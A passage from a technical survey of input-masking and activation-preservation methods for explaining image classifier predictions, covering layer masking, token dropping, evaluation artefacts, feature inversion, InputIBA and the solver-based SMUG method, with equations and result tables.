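Masking is difficult at positions where the filter lies across the border. If the program discarded the outputs at these positions, the kept region would lose a strip at every layer and could soon vanish. If it kept them and filled the gap with zeros, edge-sensitive filters would respond to the border repeatedly. Balasubramanian and Feizi show this in a photograph of a dog with a square cut out. Zero filling produced a line of high activations along the top of the square, and neighbour padding removed it.

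Layer masking also corrects the final pooling layer, which averages each channel over the whole grid. Zeros at the removed positions would pull the average toward zero, so layer masking divides it by the share of positions kept. If a channel has an activation of 2 at each of 12 kept positions on a 7-by-7 grid, the plain average is 24/49, or about 0.49, and the corrected average is 2.

Balasubramanian and Feizi removed more and more of each ImageNet photograph and averaged ResNet-50's accuracy over the share removed. These are the means over several ways of dividing up the image and several orders of removal:

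| Masking method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Black | 0.388 |
| Grey | 0.440 |
| Layer masking, zeros instead of neighbour padding | 0.450 |
| Layer masking in the first two residual blocks only | 0.510 |
| Layer masking in all layers | 0.560 |

Carrying the mask through the layers gives almost no improvement over grey masking unless padding is also used. Layer masking's advantage was largest for randomly placed 16-by-16 patches, where it scored 0.577, compared with 0.240 for grey and 0.181 for black. Black scored higher, at 0.340, when the most salient patches were masked first. Those patches tend to be close together, whereas scattered black patches form a pattern like a crossword grid.

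A further experiment tested whether the outline of a mask reveals what it hides. Balasubramanian and Feizi covered the main object exactly, then cut the same mask into quarters and moved each to the opposite corner. Black and grey masks shaped like sunglasses or an obelisk helped ResNet-50 identify the hidden object, partly because the real objects are often those colours. On average, layer masking gave the lowest accuracy with the object-shaped masks and the highest with the scrambled ones, as we would expect if the outline matters less with this method.

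Layer masking is not the best choice for every network. For a ResNet-50 whose training included images with grey patches, grey scored 0.723 on random patches and layer masking scored 0.605. Grey also scored higher on EfficientNet, 0.661 to 0.561. Grey patches are closer than layer masking to the inputs these networks were trained on.

Layer masking keeps the replacement for the removed pixels from adding strong signals of its own, but it does not restore the clean activations. A unit near the border of the masked region originally received the removed pixels and now receives padding. Deeper units draw on larger areas of the image, so more of them are affected.

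### Dropping tokens

Removing pixels is simpler in a vision transformer, which cuts the image into patches, converts each into a vector called a token, and adds a code for the patch's position. Self-attention layers then combine information across the tokens. Because these layers accept any number of tokens, Jain and colleagues delete the tokens of the removed patches after the position codes are added and pass on only the rest. This requires no replacement colour and creates no artificial border. If a region covers only part of a patch, they delete the whole token, which removes slightly more of the image than intended.

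With this method, ViT-S, a small vision transformer, kept its original predictions for many images even when large parts of them were removed. When a prediction changed, the new category was usually related to the old one. Some of this robustness comes from the architecture, because ViT-S was also much more robust than ResNet-50 when patches were blacked out. Dropping the tokens reduced the bias further. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) drops tokens for the same reason and shows masked images that vision transformers classify correctly but ResNet-50 does not.

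Jain and colleagues also examined the effect on explanations using LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which switches regions of an image off at random and fits a linear model that predicts the category score from the regions still present. Across eight replacement colours, ResNet-50's top-ranked regions agreed only slightly more than random choices would. Token dropping gives perfect agreement, but only because there is no colour to vary. A more informative test removed the top-ranked regions and counted how many predictions changed. On ViT-S, removing the regions ranked highest by its own explanations changed more predictions than using random explanations or those made for another network. On ResNet-50, using random explanations changed about as many predictions as using real ones.

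Omitting tokens still changes the activations of those that remain. Attention weights sum to one, so if a token gives weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to three tokens and we delete the first, the other two weights rise to 0.6 and 0.4. The token then receives a different mixture, even though we added no artificial pixels to the image.

A gradient search needs mask values between 0 and 1, but a token is either present or absent, so Jain and colleagues could not use token dropping with Fong and Vedaldi's optimised masks. Balasubramanian and Feizi also define layer masking for binary masks. Token dropping and layer masking therefore suit methods that sample masks, such as LIME and RISE, better than gradient searches, where rerouting is the main concern.

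### Masking artefacts in evaluation

Insertion and deletion tests also mask images, so they can give even a sound attribution map a good score for the wrong reason. In *Reliable Evaluation of Attribution Maps in CNNs*, Nieradzik, Stephani and Keuper (2024) alter pixels slightly instead of removing them. They add or subtract one brightness level out of 255 at every pixel, using the gradient to choose the direction that increases the classifier's error. They then restore the original values, starting with the highest-ranked pixels, and measure how quickly the target probability recovers.

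They checked the test on 15 combinations of dataset and network. A map of random numbers should rank last among the 16 maps, and it did in all 15 cases. Insertion ranked it last in 12 cases when starting from a blurred image and in 11 when starting from a black one, while deletion ranked it last in only 2. In the new test, the probability rose or stayed level at 96.7 per cent of the steps, whereas in the older tests it moved in the expected direction at 65 to 67 per cent. Agreement between rankings across the 15 combinations improved less, from a rank correlation of 0.432 for blurred insertion to 0.466 for the new test.

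The test ranked SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image, first and the plain gradient method second on all three datasets. The test's design may partly explain this ranking. For small changes, the increase in error is roughly the size of the change multiplied by the sum of the absolute gradients, so restoring the pixels with the largest gradients should reduce the error almost by construction. Balasubramanian and Feizi similarly object to slight perturbations in general because a network can rely heavily on a region and still be insensitive to small changes in it. Although the pixel values stay realistic, a change that overturns a prediction must also alter some hidden activations.

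Hsieh, Fang and Wei (2026), in *AIM*, build on this idea with Adversarial Information Masking. They first compute an adversarial version of the whole input, strong enough to bring accuracy down to about chance. They then copy its values into the selected features only, once with the most relevant features first and once with the least relevant first. For a random map, the two accuracy curves should coincide. Any average gap between them comes from the masking and not from the map:

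| Input features | Adversarial values | Interpolation (extended ROAD) | Zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 0.000 | 0.022 | −0.001 |
| Audio, waveform | 0.003 | 0.006 | 0.003 |
| Audio, spectrogram | 0.001 | 0.088 | 0.002 |
| Brain recordings (EEG), channels | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.046 |
| EEG, time | 0.003 | 0.006 | 0.126 |
| EEG, frequency | 0.003 | 0.002 | 0.069 |

The advantage over zeros is therefore limited to EEG. On images, zeros pass this check but fail in another way. Masking image features in random order with zeros reduced accuracy, on average over the masking steps, by 76 per cent of the drop caused by full masking. The figure was 53 per cent with adversarial values and 54 per cent with interpolation.

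Hsieh and colleagues also compared the rankings of attribution methods from the two orders of removal. Adversarial values gave the most consistent rankings in 30 of 48 configurations, but interpolation was more consistent on all three ImageNet networks, with correlations of 0.756 to 0.818 against 0.486 to 0.605 for adversarial values. Zeros gave negative correlations on those networks, so methods that ranked well in one order tended to rank poorly in the other. The researchers warn that interpolation may be consistent because it leaves some of the original information in place. Adversarial values have a different drawback for preserving activations, since they are meant to push the network away from its clean answer.

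### Rerouting without artificial pixels

All these methods deal with signals that come from the replacement. Hidden units can also switch on because part of the real input is missing. In the three-input network, $h_2$ does so even if we leave $x_1$ out of the sums.

A 224-by-224 image has 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels, so an optimiser can search among $2^{196}$ possible sets of tokens to keep, none of which contains an artificial pixel. Some of those sets might produce the target category through features that the full photograph did not use. The same problem applies to realistic infill, where the optimiser would search among natural-looking images. Restricting the inputs could well make such rerouting harder, but it does not specify which hidden features the network should use.

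Zhang and McMillan suggest that ROAD imputation or perturbations like those of Nieradzik and colleagues may limit rerouting, but they do not test this. Their matched-reference comparison gives little reason to expect it, because the gap between the unconstrained and filtered searches was larger with blur than with zeros. However, blur also leaves more information in the image, so it is a poor proxy for good imputation. A direct test would be to run Unconstrained EQO with imputed or generated fill and check whether its score persists when the channels behind the clean prediction are switched off.

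## Which activations to preserve, and how strictly

Activation preservation rules out masks that change the hidden activations too much, so it needs a limit on how much they may change. The strictest limit, allowing no change in any activation, does not work.

### Why an exact match leaves nothing to mask

Suppose a network's first layer $g$ is lossless, meaning that two different inputs never produce the same activations. Then $g(\tilde{x}) = g(x)$ implies $\tilde{x} = x$. The clean and masked inputs differ by

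$$x - \tilde{x} = (1 - m) \odot (x - r),$$

so the mask value must be 1 wherever the photograph differs from the reference. The only permitted mask keeps the whole photograph.

In the early layers of image classifiers, the activations nearly determine the image. In *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014) recorded the activations a photograph produces at one layer, then used gradient descent to turn random noise into an image with nearly the same activations. They did this for every layer of a close copy of AlexNet, an early eight-layer classifier, and concluded that its first few layers are essentially an invertible code of the image.

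For language models, the result is stronger and does not weaken with depth. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that transformer language models map different texts to different hidden states, and found no collisions in billions of tests on six models. According to *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026), GPT-2 meets all the conditions of the proof, so each matrix of its last-layer hidden states comes from exactly one sequence of tokens. A method that required these hidden states to match exactly could not replace any word of the prompt.

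When a layer discards information, a mask may still be able to remove some inputs without changing the layer's activations. In the three-input network from earlier, it can remove $x_3$ but not $x_1$ or $x_2$, and it can't rank those two.

Practical methods therefore accept an approximate match, but keeping the whole image still gives the best match. Du, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Explanation of DNN-based Prediction with Guided Feature Inversion*, match activations at a late layer. They note that the error is zero when the mask keeps everything, so they add a penalty on the mask's area.

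The penalty forces the search to remove parts of the input, but not specifically the irrelevant parts. Zhang and McMillan make the related point, in the September 2025 version of their paper, that plain similarity discourages the removal of irrelevant features. Grass behind a dog activates hidden units too, so removing it lowers similarity whether or not those units affect the "dog" score. Du and colleagues give the example of a photograph of an elephant and a zebra, which the network VGG-19 labelled "African elephant" with 95.3 per cent confidence and "zebra" with 0.2 per cent. Matching the activations produced a mask that covered both animals, and separating them required a second stage that used the category score.

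### What the on/off pattern determines

A looser rule would let activations change in size as long as the same set of units stays active. In a ReLU network, the original and modified inputs would then pass through exactly the same affine function.

Let $D_\ell$ be a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each active unit in layer $\ell$ and a 0 for each inactive one. With weights $W_\ell$ and constants $b_\ell$, the layer computes

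$$h_\ell = D_\ell\,(W_\ell h_{\ell-1} + b_\ell).$$

If the clean and masked inputs have the same on/off pattern, the same matrices $D_\ell$ apply to both. Substituting each layer into the next, up to the output weights $w$, gives a single linear function plus a constant:

$$f(x) = a^\top x + c, \qquad a^\top = w^\top D_L W_L \cdots D_1 W_1.$$

The vector $a$ is the gradient of $f$ at the clean input. Subtracting the clean output from the masked one removes the constant:

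$$f(\tilde{x}) - f(x) = \nabla f(x)^\top (\tilde{x} - x).$$

The equation is exact for a change of any size that keeps the same activation pattern, whereas gradients normally predict only the effect of small changes. The three-input network has a clean gradient of (2, 2, 0), which predicts that removing $x_2$ will lower the output by 2 × 1, from 6 to 4, and this is correct. For $x_1$, the same calculation predicts an output of 2, but the true output is 5 because $h_2$ switches on.

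The formula describes logits, not softmax probabilities. VGG-16's pooling layers pass on the largest of four neighbouring values, so for this network the pattern must also specify which neighbour is largest.

Strict preservation of the pattern would leave a mask search with little to do. With one value per pixel, the change in the logit becomes

$$-\sum_u (1 - m(u))\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_u}\,(x_u - r_u),$$

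a sum of separate contributions. The best mask of a given area simply keeps the pixels with the largest products of gradient and difference from the reference, which one backward pass can supply. But that mask may itself break the pattern. Blacking out half a photograph removes the input of many active units, and some of them will switch off.

A one-sided rule is more realistic. It requires inactive units to stay inactive but lets active ones switch off. Only units that were active on the clean input can then be active on the masked input, so masking opens no new routes for a signal from a pixel to the output. However, the linear formula no longer holds in general, and a route that carried almost no signal can become important. For example, a channel's activation may rise from 0.01 on the clean photograph to 50 on the masked one without breaking the rule.

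The on/off states of a layer's units can hold most of the layer's information. Dosovitskiy and Brox (2015), in *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks*, trained a separate network for each AlexNet layer to reconstruct photographs from that layer's activations. They replaced all the nonzero activations in a layer with one fixed positive value. In the first two dense layers, especially the first, this hardly changed the reconstructions. Setting a random half of the activations to zero degraded them more.

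For those layers, preserving the pattern is nearly as strict a constraint as preserving the values. The sizes still indicated importance to some extent, since discarding the weakest half of the activations did much less harm than discarding a random half. The result also depends on training, since networks that Dosovitskiy and Brox trained to reproduce their own input were very sensitive to the same changes.

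### The choice of rule

The main rules differ in what they allow for a unit that was active on the clean input, here at 2, and for one that was inactive. Zhang and McMillan define a gradient filter for each of them:

| Rule | Unit at 2 on the clean input | Unit at 0 on the clean input | Filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact values | must stay at 2 | must stay at 0 | VM |
| On/off states | any value above 0 | must stay at 0 | BM |
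| Upper limits | 0 to 2 | must stay at 0 | IVM |
| Lower limits | 2 or more | any value | AVM |
| Inactive units only | any value | must stay at 0 | IBM |

These are the ideal rules. The filters only block some of the updates that would break them.

Upper limits suit masking well because removing part of an image should only remove evidence. But some pixels matter mainly because they suppress a hidden unit. Removing such a pixel would push the unit above its limit, so the mask has to keep the pixel even if it supplies no direct evidence for the category. Upper limits also let units that count against the target fall, so the target's score can exceed its value on the clean image. This may be why part of the porcupine photograph scored higher than the whole.

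Lower limits on activations preserve the original evidence but allow any amount of new evidence. They are therefore a weak defence against rerouting, which needs those additional activations.

None of the rules in the table considers whether a unit matters to the prediction. A weighted penalty can do so:

$$\sum_j s_j\,\big|\tilde{h}_j - h_j\big|,$$

where $h_j$ and $\tilde{h}_j$ are the clean and masked activations of unit $j$ and $s_j$ is its relevance to the target. Units that respond only to the grass can then change cheaply. The difficulty is in choosing $s_j$. One natural choice is the unit's contribution to the clean score, its activation multiplied by its gradient. But every inactive unit then has a weight of zero and can rise for free, which is the very thing that the penalty should prevent. In the three-input network, $h_2$ has a contribution of 0 and a gradient of 3, so weighting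 by the gradient alone would protect it. In a deeper network even the gradient can be zero, if all the later units that a unit feeds are inactive on the clean input.

Zhang and McMillan start from a penalty of this form and measure relevance by the size of the gradient on the current masked input. The search recomputes this gradient at every step, so an inactive route gains weight once it becomes active. The weights later cancel in their derivation, and the resulting filter applies the same rule to every unit.

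Another option is to compare the masked activations with those of many ordinary images instead of the one being explained. If a layer has mean activations $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ over a large set of photographs, the penalty could be

$$(\tilde{h} - \mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (\tilde{h} - \mu).$$

This penalty discourages combinations of activations that real photographs rarely produce, such as those from a grid of black squares. It permits any ordinary combination, including one that belongs to a completely different picture. If inputs like (0, 1, 1) are common, an active $h_2$ is ordinary, so the penalty does not discourage it. Liu and Chen's detector for planted pathways in language models had the same limitation.

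### Early layers or late layers

In a network like VGG-16, where each layer takes as input only the output of the layer before it, an exact match at an early layer guarantees a match at every later one. Matching an early layer is therefore a stricter constraint than matching a late one, which can leave earlier activations different. However, early layers also encode far more detail about the image than the prediction needs.

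Mahendran and Vedaldi's reconstructions from the convolutional layers still resembled the photograph, though they grew blurrier with depth. Those from the dense layers were arrangements of similar parts. For example, one photograph of a flamingo came back as several copies of the bird or its parts in different places and sizes. Dosovitskiy and Brox also found that reconstruction error roughly doubled from the last convolutional layer to the first dense one. However, their networks recovered colours and rough positions even from the final category scores, whereas Mahendran and Vedaldi's deepest reconstructions had lost both.

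Mahendran and Vedaldi searched for any image that fits the activations, whereas Dosovitskiy and Brox's networks estimate the average of all natural photographs that could have produced them, using what they learned about photographs in training. A late layer's activations can therefore contain traces of colour and position even if an image with the wrong colours and positions also matches them.

Earlier activations can therefore change even when a late layer's activations match. When Mahendran and Vedaldi greatly weakened their penalty on unnatural images, the resulting images still matched the target activations very accurately but barely resembled anything natural. A mask has less freedom because it can only mix the photograph with the reference, but it could also produce an unnatural image that matches the activations.

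Du and colleagues chose the last pooling layer before the dense layers as a compromise, because the dense layers discard the object's location. They did not test this choice against other layers. Their paper compares layers only as sources of the channels used to build the mask.

Zhang and McMillan did compare layers, by applying the VM filter to different parts of VGG-16. Their numbering runs to 30 because it counts ReLU and pooling steps as well as convolutions. The squared error and cosine similarity compare clean and masked activations at the end of the convolutional part:

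| Layers with the filter | Insertion | Deletion | Mean squared error | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (Unconstrained EQO) | 0.729 | 0.185 | 3.619 | 0.344 |
| 1–4 | 0.550 | 0.114 | 0.610 | 0.664 |
| 1–8 | 0.544 | 0.113 | 0.584 | 0.673 |
| 1–16 | 0.525 | 0.113 | 0.559 | 0.681 |
| 16–30 | 0.430 | 0.069 | 0.717 | 0.603 |
| All | 0.512 | 0.117 | 0.545 | 0.688 |

Filtering only the first four layers removes most of the error at the end of the network. Filtering layers 16–30 removes less, even though that range includes the layer where Zhang and McMillan measured the error. They consider this consistent with early deviations propagating forward. They filter all the layers by default, although extending the filter from layers 1–16 to the rest changes little.

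The row for layers 16–30 is hard to interpret, however. Its insertion score was 0.430, and the maps were diffuse. We would expect a score of at least 0.512, because a filter on half the layers restricts the search less than a filter on all of them. The partial filter seems to have made the search work badly, which could explain some of the poor match. Yet the same maps have the best deletion score in the table, so they do highlight pixels that the prediction depends on. All of these results come from one filter on one network.

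### Measuring the match

For a layer with $n$ units, the two usual measures are

$$\text{MSE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_j (\tilde{h}_j - h_j)^2, \qquad \cos = \frac{\sum_j h_j \tilde{h}_j}{\lVert h \rVert\, \lVert \tilde{h} \rVert}.$$

Mean squared error is 0 for a perfect match. Cosine similarity is 1 when the two lists of activations are proportional, and for ReLU activations it can't fall below 0.

Squared error and cosine similarity measure different changes. The three-input network has clean activations of (3, 0). Keeping only $x_2$ gives (1, 0), and keeping $x_2$ and $x_3$ gives (1, 1), where most of the output comes from the newly active unit. The mean squared errors are close, at 2 and 2.5, because losing old evidence and gaining new evidence both count as error. The cosines are 1 and 0.71, which separates the cases clearly. But activations of (30, 0) also have a cosine of 1 with the clean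 ones, despite being ten times too strong. It makes sense to report both measures, as Zhang and McMillan do.

Squared error also depends on the scale of a layer's activations. For the VM maps on VGG-16, the error is 7.455 at layer 15 and 0.545 at layer 29, although the cosines are nearly equal at 0.675 and 0.688. A plain sum of squared errors over these two layers would mostly reflect the error at layer 15. Mahendran and Vedaldi divide the distance between two sets of activations by the average distance between those of different photographs, because otherwise a distance of 0.1 might be very large for one representation and 100,000 very small for another.

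One divisor per layer is not enough for many transformers, in which a few dimensions of the hidden state take far larger values than the rest. Imagine a state with one dimension at 100 and 999 dimensions at 1. Reversing the sign of all 999 leaves a cosine of

$$\frac{10{,}000 - 999}{10{,}000 + 999} \approx 0.82,$$

and setting them all to zero leaves 0.95. Squared error has a similar problem, since a 10 per cent change in the large dimension counts as much as wiping out 100 of the others. Subtracting each dimension's mean over many inputs and dividing by its standard deviation puts them on a common scale. It also gives dimensions that hardly matter to the model the same weight as important ones.

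Even a well-scaled measure doesn't account for how later layers use the activations. Suppose the target logit is $10h_1 + 0.1h_2$ and the clean activations are (1, 10), which gives a logit of 11. Halving $h_1$ gives a mean squared error of 0.125 and a cosine similarity of 0.999, and the logit falls to 6. Halving $h_2$ gives a mean squared error of 12.5 and a cosine similarity of 0.995, but the logit falls only to 10.5. Both measures rate halving $h_1$ as the smaller change, although it lowers the logit more. The harmless edits that Grant and colleagues describe are the extreme case, because they change the activations but leave the next layer's input unchanged.

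In Zhang and McMillan's results, how closely a filter matched the clean activations on photographs did not reliably predict whether it would stop the search from creating false evidence on other images. On ConvNeXt-Tiny, a newer convolutional network, the lower-limit filter AVM gave the closest match. Yet when the input was an entirely black image, the search still produced the target category in 20.7 per cent of cases with AVM, compared with 0.1 per cent with VM.

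Integrated Gradients, which scores pixels by averaging gradients along a path from the reference to the photograph, shows the opposite mismatch. On VGG-16, its masked inputs have a lower cosine similarity than those of Unconstrained EQO (0.260 against 0.344). But it depends more on the channels behind the clean prediction, since it keeps a far smaller share of its insertion score when they are switched off. Squared error reverses the cosine ranking, at 1.173 for Integrated Gradients and 3.619 for Unconstrained EQO. The comparison is somewhat uneven because Integrated Gradients has an insertion score of only 0.098 to begin with.

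## Penalising the distance from the original activations

The most direct way to preserve activations is to make the search pay for changing them. For one hidden layer with clean activations $h$ and masked activations $\tilde{h}$, this means adding a distance to the usual objective:

$$\min_m \; -f_c(\tilde{x}) \;+\; \beta\,\lVert \tilde{h} - h \rVert^2 \;+\; \lambda \sum_u m(u).$$

The weight $\beta$ determines how much the score must rise to offset a given change in activations. Each constrained layer needs its own distance and normally its own weight. The main methods that match activations all depart from this formula. Two match activations in one step and optimise the category score in another, and a third replaces the penalty with a hard limit.

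### Feature inversion

The distance term is older than its use in attribution. To reconstruct a photograph from its activations at one layer, Mahendran and Vedaldi searched for an image $x'$ that minimises

$$\frac{\lVert h(x') - h \rVert^2}{\lVert h \rVert^2} + R(x').$$

Dividing by $\lVert h \rVert^2$ puts all layers on a common scale. The error is 0 for a perfect match and 1 for an image that produces no activations. The term $R$ penalises extreme pixel values and abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels, to keep the result close to a natural image.

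Even with this common scale, Mahendran and Vedaldi needed different weights for different layers. They tried three weights for the roughness penalty on 100 photographs. The table gives the remaining distance as a percentage of the average distance between different photographs, with their chosen weight for each layer in bold:

| Layer | Weight 0.5 | Weight 5 | Weight 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First convolution | **10.0** | 20.2 | 40.8 |
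| Third convolution | 14.5 | **14.4** | 25.6 |
| Last convolution | 12.6 | 15.4 | **25.7** |
| Category scores | 5.3 | 5.9 | **8.5** |

For the last convolution, they chose a weight that gave twice the error of the smallest weight. They chose it partly by eye, because they wanted images that a person could interpret. This is sensible for visualisation but riskier for attribution, where choosing a weight because the maps look right could hide a network's reliance on something odd.

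Researchers have since applied inversion to language models. The work from 2025 and 2026 described in the previous section is an example, though it aims to recover a prompt from hidden states rather than to score the prompt's words.

### Guided feature inversion

Du and colleagues turned inversion into an attribution method. They considered comparing the photograph with its reconstruction pixel by pixel, but found that neighbouring pixels with similar colour and texture could get very different scores. They therefore kept the distance and restricted the image, which can only be a mixture of the photograph and a blurred copy:

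$$\min_m \; \lVert \tilde{h} - h \rVert^2 + \frac{\alpha}{d} \sum_u m(u),$$

where $d$ is the number of pixels and $h$ holds the 25,088 activations of VGG-19's last pooling layer.

This loss does not include the category being explained, so blurring any prominent object raises the distance. This is why the mask in the earlier example covered both the elephant and the zebra. The area term can still make the search drop some objects. In a photograph of several cars, the mask mostly highlighted the one in the centre.

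A mask with a free value for every pixel also produced scattered artefacts, so Du and colleagues build the mask from the network's own feature maps. The full procedure for VGG-19 is:

1. Run the clean photograph and store the 512 feature maps of the last convolutional layer, along with the activations of the pooling layer after it.
2. Give every feature map a weight $\omega_i$ of 0.1. Add the weighted maps, rescale the sum to run from 0 to 1, and enlarge it from 14 by 14 to the size of the photograph. This is the mask.
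3. For 10 steps, adjust the weights to reduce the distance at the pooling layer plus 10 times the sum of the weights. Weights cannot go below zero.
4. For another 70 steps, adjust the same weights to reduce a loss that depends on the category.

The loss in step 4 is

$$-p_c(\tilde{x}) + \lambda\, p_c(\tilde{x}_{\text{bg}}) + \delta \sum_i \omega_i,$$

where $p_c$ is the category's probability and $\tilde{x}_{\text{bg}}$ is the opposite picture, with the highlighted part blurred and the rest intact. A good mask keeps the probability high in the first picture and low in the second.

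This loss does not include the activation distance. The distance determines where the 70 steps start, but after that the search can move the pooling activations any distance from their clean values if this raises the category's probability. The way the program builds the mask still constrains the final map. There are 512 adjustable numbers instead of 50,176, and the mask can highlight only places where some channel was active on the clean photograph. This probably rules out many adversarial patterns, much as Fong and Vedaldi's coarse grid does, but it limits the mask's shape and not the activations that the masked image produces.

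The penalty on the weights also controls the mask's area only loosely. The program rescales the mask, so halving every weight halves the penalty without changing the mask.

Du and colleagues tested the maps mainly by how well they locate objects. On the ImageNet validation set, they thresholded each map, drew the tightest box around what remained, and counted an error if that box overlapped too little with a human-drawn one. Their method's error rate was 38.2 per cent, compared with 41.7 for the gradient method and 43.2 for Fong and Vedaldi's masks. Only a separately trained masking network did better, at 36.9.

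The choice of feature maps changed the error by more than most of the gaps between methods. Building the mask from the second-to-last convolutional layer raised the error to 49.2 per cent, and using the fourth pooling layer raised it to 54.0. This suggests that much of the localisation comes from the feature maps. Du and colleagues did not run the category stage without the matching stage, so we can't tell how much the distance term contributed.

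On PASCAL VOC07, whose photographs often contain several kinds of object, they checked whether the highest-scoring point fell inside a box around an object of the right category. It did 54.7 per cent of the time, compared with 55.0 per cent for Grad-CAM and 48.3 per cent for choosing the centre of the image.

The robustness experiment uses a single photograph of a trailer truck, which the network classified correctly with 95.8 per cent confidence. After an adversarial change to the photograph, the network classified it as a container ship with 48.0 per cent confidence. The method still highlighted the truck when used to explain the class "trailer truck" on the altered photograph. Du and colleagues take this as a sign that the method is quite robust, but they give no success rate over many images. The experiment also concerns tampering with the photograph before the explanation starts, which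 is a different danger from rerouting.

### Matching only the predictive features

For an image of a dog on grass, the matching stage of guided feature inversion aims to preserve the grass as well as the dog. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2021) introduced InputIBA, which avoids this by first identifying the hidden features that matter for the prediction and then looking for an input mask that reproduces those features.

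The selection uses an information bottleneck, a device from an earlier method called IBA. It mixes the activations $h$ of one hidden layer with random noise $\varepsilon$:

$$z = \lambda \odot h + (1 - \lambda) \odot \varepsilon.$$

Each activation has its own $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. At 1 the activation passes through unchanged, and at 0 the later layers receive only noise with a typical mean and spread. The search minimises the network's classification error plus $\beta$ times the mutual information between the original activations $h$ and their noisy version $z$, which measures how much information about $h$ remains in $z$. The best solution uses noise to remove whatever the prediction doesn't need. The resulting noisy activations are written $z^*$.

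Why not put the bottleneck directly on the pixels? IBA estimates the information by assuming that $z$ follows a simple bell curve, which is reasonable in deep layers but overstates the information in early ones. In an example with a broom, the method assigned less and less to the broom as the researchers moved the bottleneck towards the first layer. InputIBA therefore selects features at a deeper layer (the eighth convolution of VGG-16) and carries the selection back to the pixels by solving

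$$\min_{m} \; D\big[\,P(f(\tilde{x}))\;\big\|\;P(z^*)\,\big], \qquad \tilde{x} = m \odot x + (1-m) \odot \varepsilon_G.$$

Here $f$ is the network up to the chosen layer and $\varepsilon_G$ is noise whose mean and spread the search also learns. Both sides are random, so the method compares two distributions. $D$ is the Wasserstein distance, roughly the average distance samples from one distribution would have to move to turn it into the other. A small second network estimates this distance by learning to tell the two kinds of sample apart, while the mask is trained to make them indistinguishable.

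A final search then puts a bottleneck on the pixels and again minimises classification error plus a penalty on information. It does not compare hidden activations again, but the matched mask $m$ determines the penalty at each pixel. For a pixel one standard deviation from the mean that the final mask keeps at 0.9, the penalty is zero if the matched mask had a 1 there and about 2.2 units of information if it had a 0. The match therefore still influences the result, which is an improvement on using it only as a starting point.

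However, where the bottleneck discards a unit, $z^*$ contains typical activity for that unit, which may be well above zero even if the unit was inactive on the clean photograph. Matching $z^*$ then encourages the masked input to activate the unit. The bottleneck will preserve an inactive unit if noise there would damage the prediction, but its objective does not favour preserving one whose activity would help the target category, which is the kind of unit that rerouting uses.

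On ImageNet photographs with VGG-16, InputIBA had these scores:

| Method | Insertion | Deletion | Effective heat ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| InputIBA | 0.710 | 0.045 | 0.476 |
| IBA | 0.713 | 0.090 | 0.356 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.703 | 0.133 | 0.283 |
| Extremal perturbation | 0.676 | 0.135 | 0.421 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.529 | 0.132 | 0.421 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.358 | 0.210 | 0.155 |

The effective heat ratio measures how much of a map's strength lies inside the human-drawn box around the object. InputIBA and IBA have almost the same insertion score, but InputIBA does better on deletion, halving IBA's score. This is encouraging because Unconstrained EQO, in contrast, has a very high insertion score and poor deletion. But InputIBA also produces much finer maps than IBA and Grad-CAM, and deletion tends to favour sharp maps.

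The heat ratio deserves less weight because guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient method, ties with extremal perturbation on it. Zhang and colleagues cite proof that guided backpropagation largely redraws the image instead of explaining the prediction. When they removed the highest-ranked pixels from CIFAR-10 images and retrained the network, Grad-CAM and extremal perturbation did slightly better than InputIBA. Smoothing InputIBA's maps removed this difference. None of these experiments measures how close the hidden activations end up to their clean values, or to $z^*$.

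### A solver in place of a penalty

A penalty can always be outbid, because a large enough gain elsewhere in the loss pays for any change in activations. A hard constraint cannot. Sahoo, Venugopalan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Symbolic Methods using Gradients for Neural Model Explanation*, hand the problem to an SMT solver, a program that takes a set of logical and arithmetic conditions and finds values that satisfy them all, or reports that it can't. Their method, SMUG, looks for the smallest mask of zeros and ones that keeps certain first-layer units active:

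$$\min_M \sum_u M(u) \quad \text{such that} \quad a_t(M \odot x) > \gamma\, a_t(x) \;\text{ for every selected unit } t.$$

Here $a_t$ is the activation of unit $t$, which must exceed a fraction $\gamma$ of its clean value. SMUG applies Integrated Gradients to the first layer's activations instead of the pixels and selects the 3,000 units with the highest scores. The first layer only computes a weighted sum before its ReLU, so each condition is a linear inequality. After solving, SMUG scores each kept pixel by adding the scores of the selected units that receive input from it.

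If the solver finishes, no smaller mask satisfies the conditions. Gradient descent does not guarantee this and may stop at a poor solution without any sign that it has. The solver also needs no step size, and no weight to balance preserving the activations against reducing the mask's area.

The guarantee covers rather little, though. It applies only to the selected units, and GoogLeNet, the network in the ImageNet experiments, has about 800,000 units in its first layer. The other units are unconstrained and can even switch on. The conditions are also only lower limits, so a selected unit can rise far above its clean value. They don't constrain later layers or the output, so the network may classify the masked photograph differently. Sahoo and colleagues deliberately leave the output unconstrained because they distrust network predictions on heavily masked images. As a result, SMUG can't exploit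 the output score in its mask search, but it also can't rule out a different computation above the first layer.

In the ImageNet experiments, Sahoo and colleagues set $\gamma$ to 0, so a selected unit only has to stay above zero. One condition they print shows how weak this requirement is. A unit receives input from nine blocks of 4 by 4 pixels, whose contributions add up to a clean activation of 539.92. One block contributes 639.97, offsetting negative contributions from others. Keeping that block alone gives 639.39, more than the clean value. Keeping only a different block, which contributes 4.88, gives 4.30, less than 1 per cent of the clean value. Both masks keep one block, and both satisfy the condition with $\gamma = 0$. With $\gamma = 0.5$, only the first would. Sahoo and colleagues found that higher values of $\gamma$ produced larger masks and shorter solving times.

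Encoding the whole network would give a much stronger guarantee, but it is hopelessly slow. They tried it on handwritten digits with a network that has one hidden layer of 32 units. With a limit of 60 minutes per image, the solver succeeded on 34 of 100 images, taking about 36 minutes on average, and on none of the 0s or 3s. (The main text gives 41 successes, without stating a time limit.)

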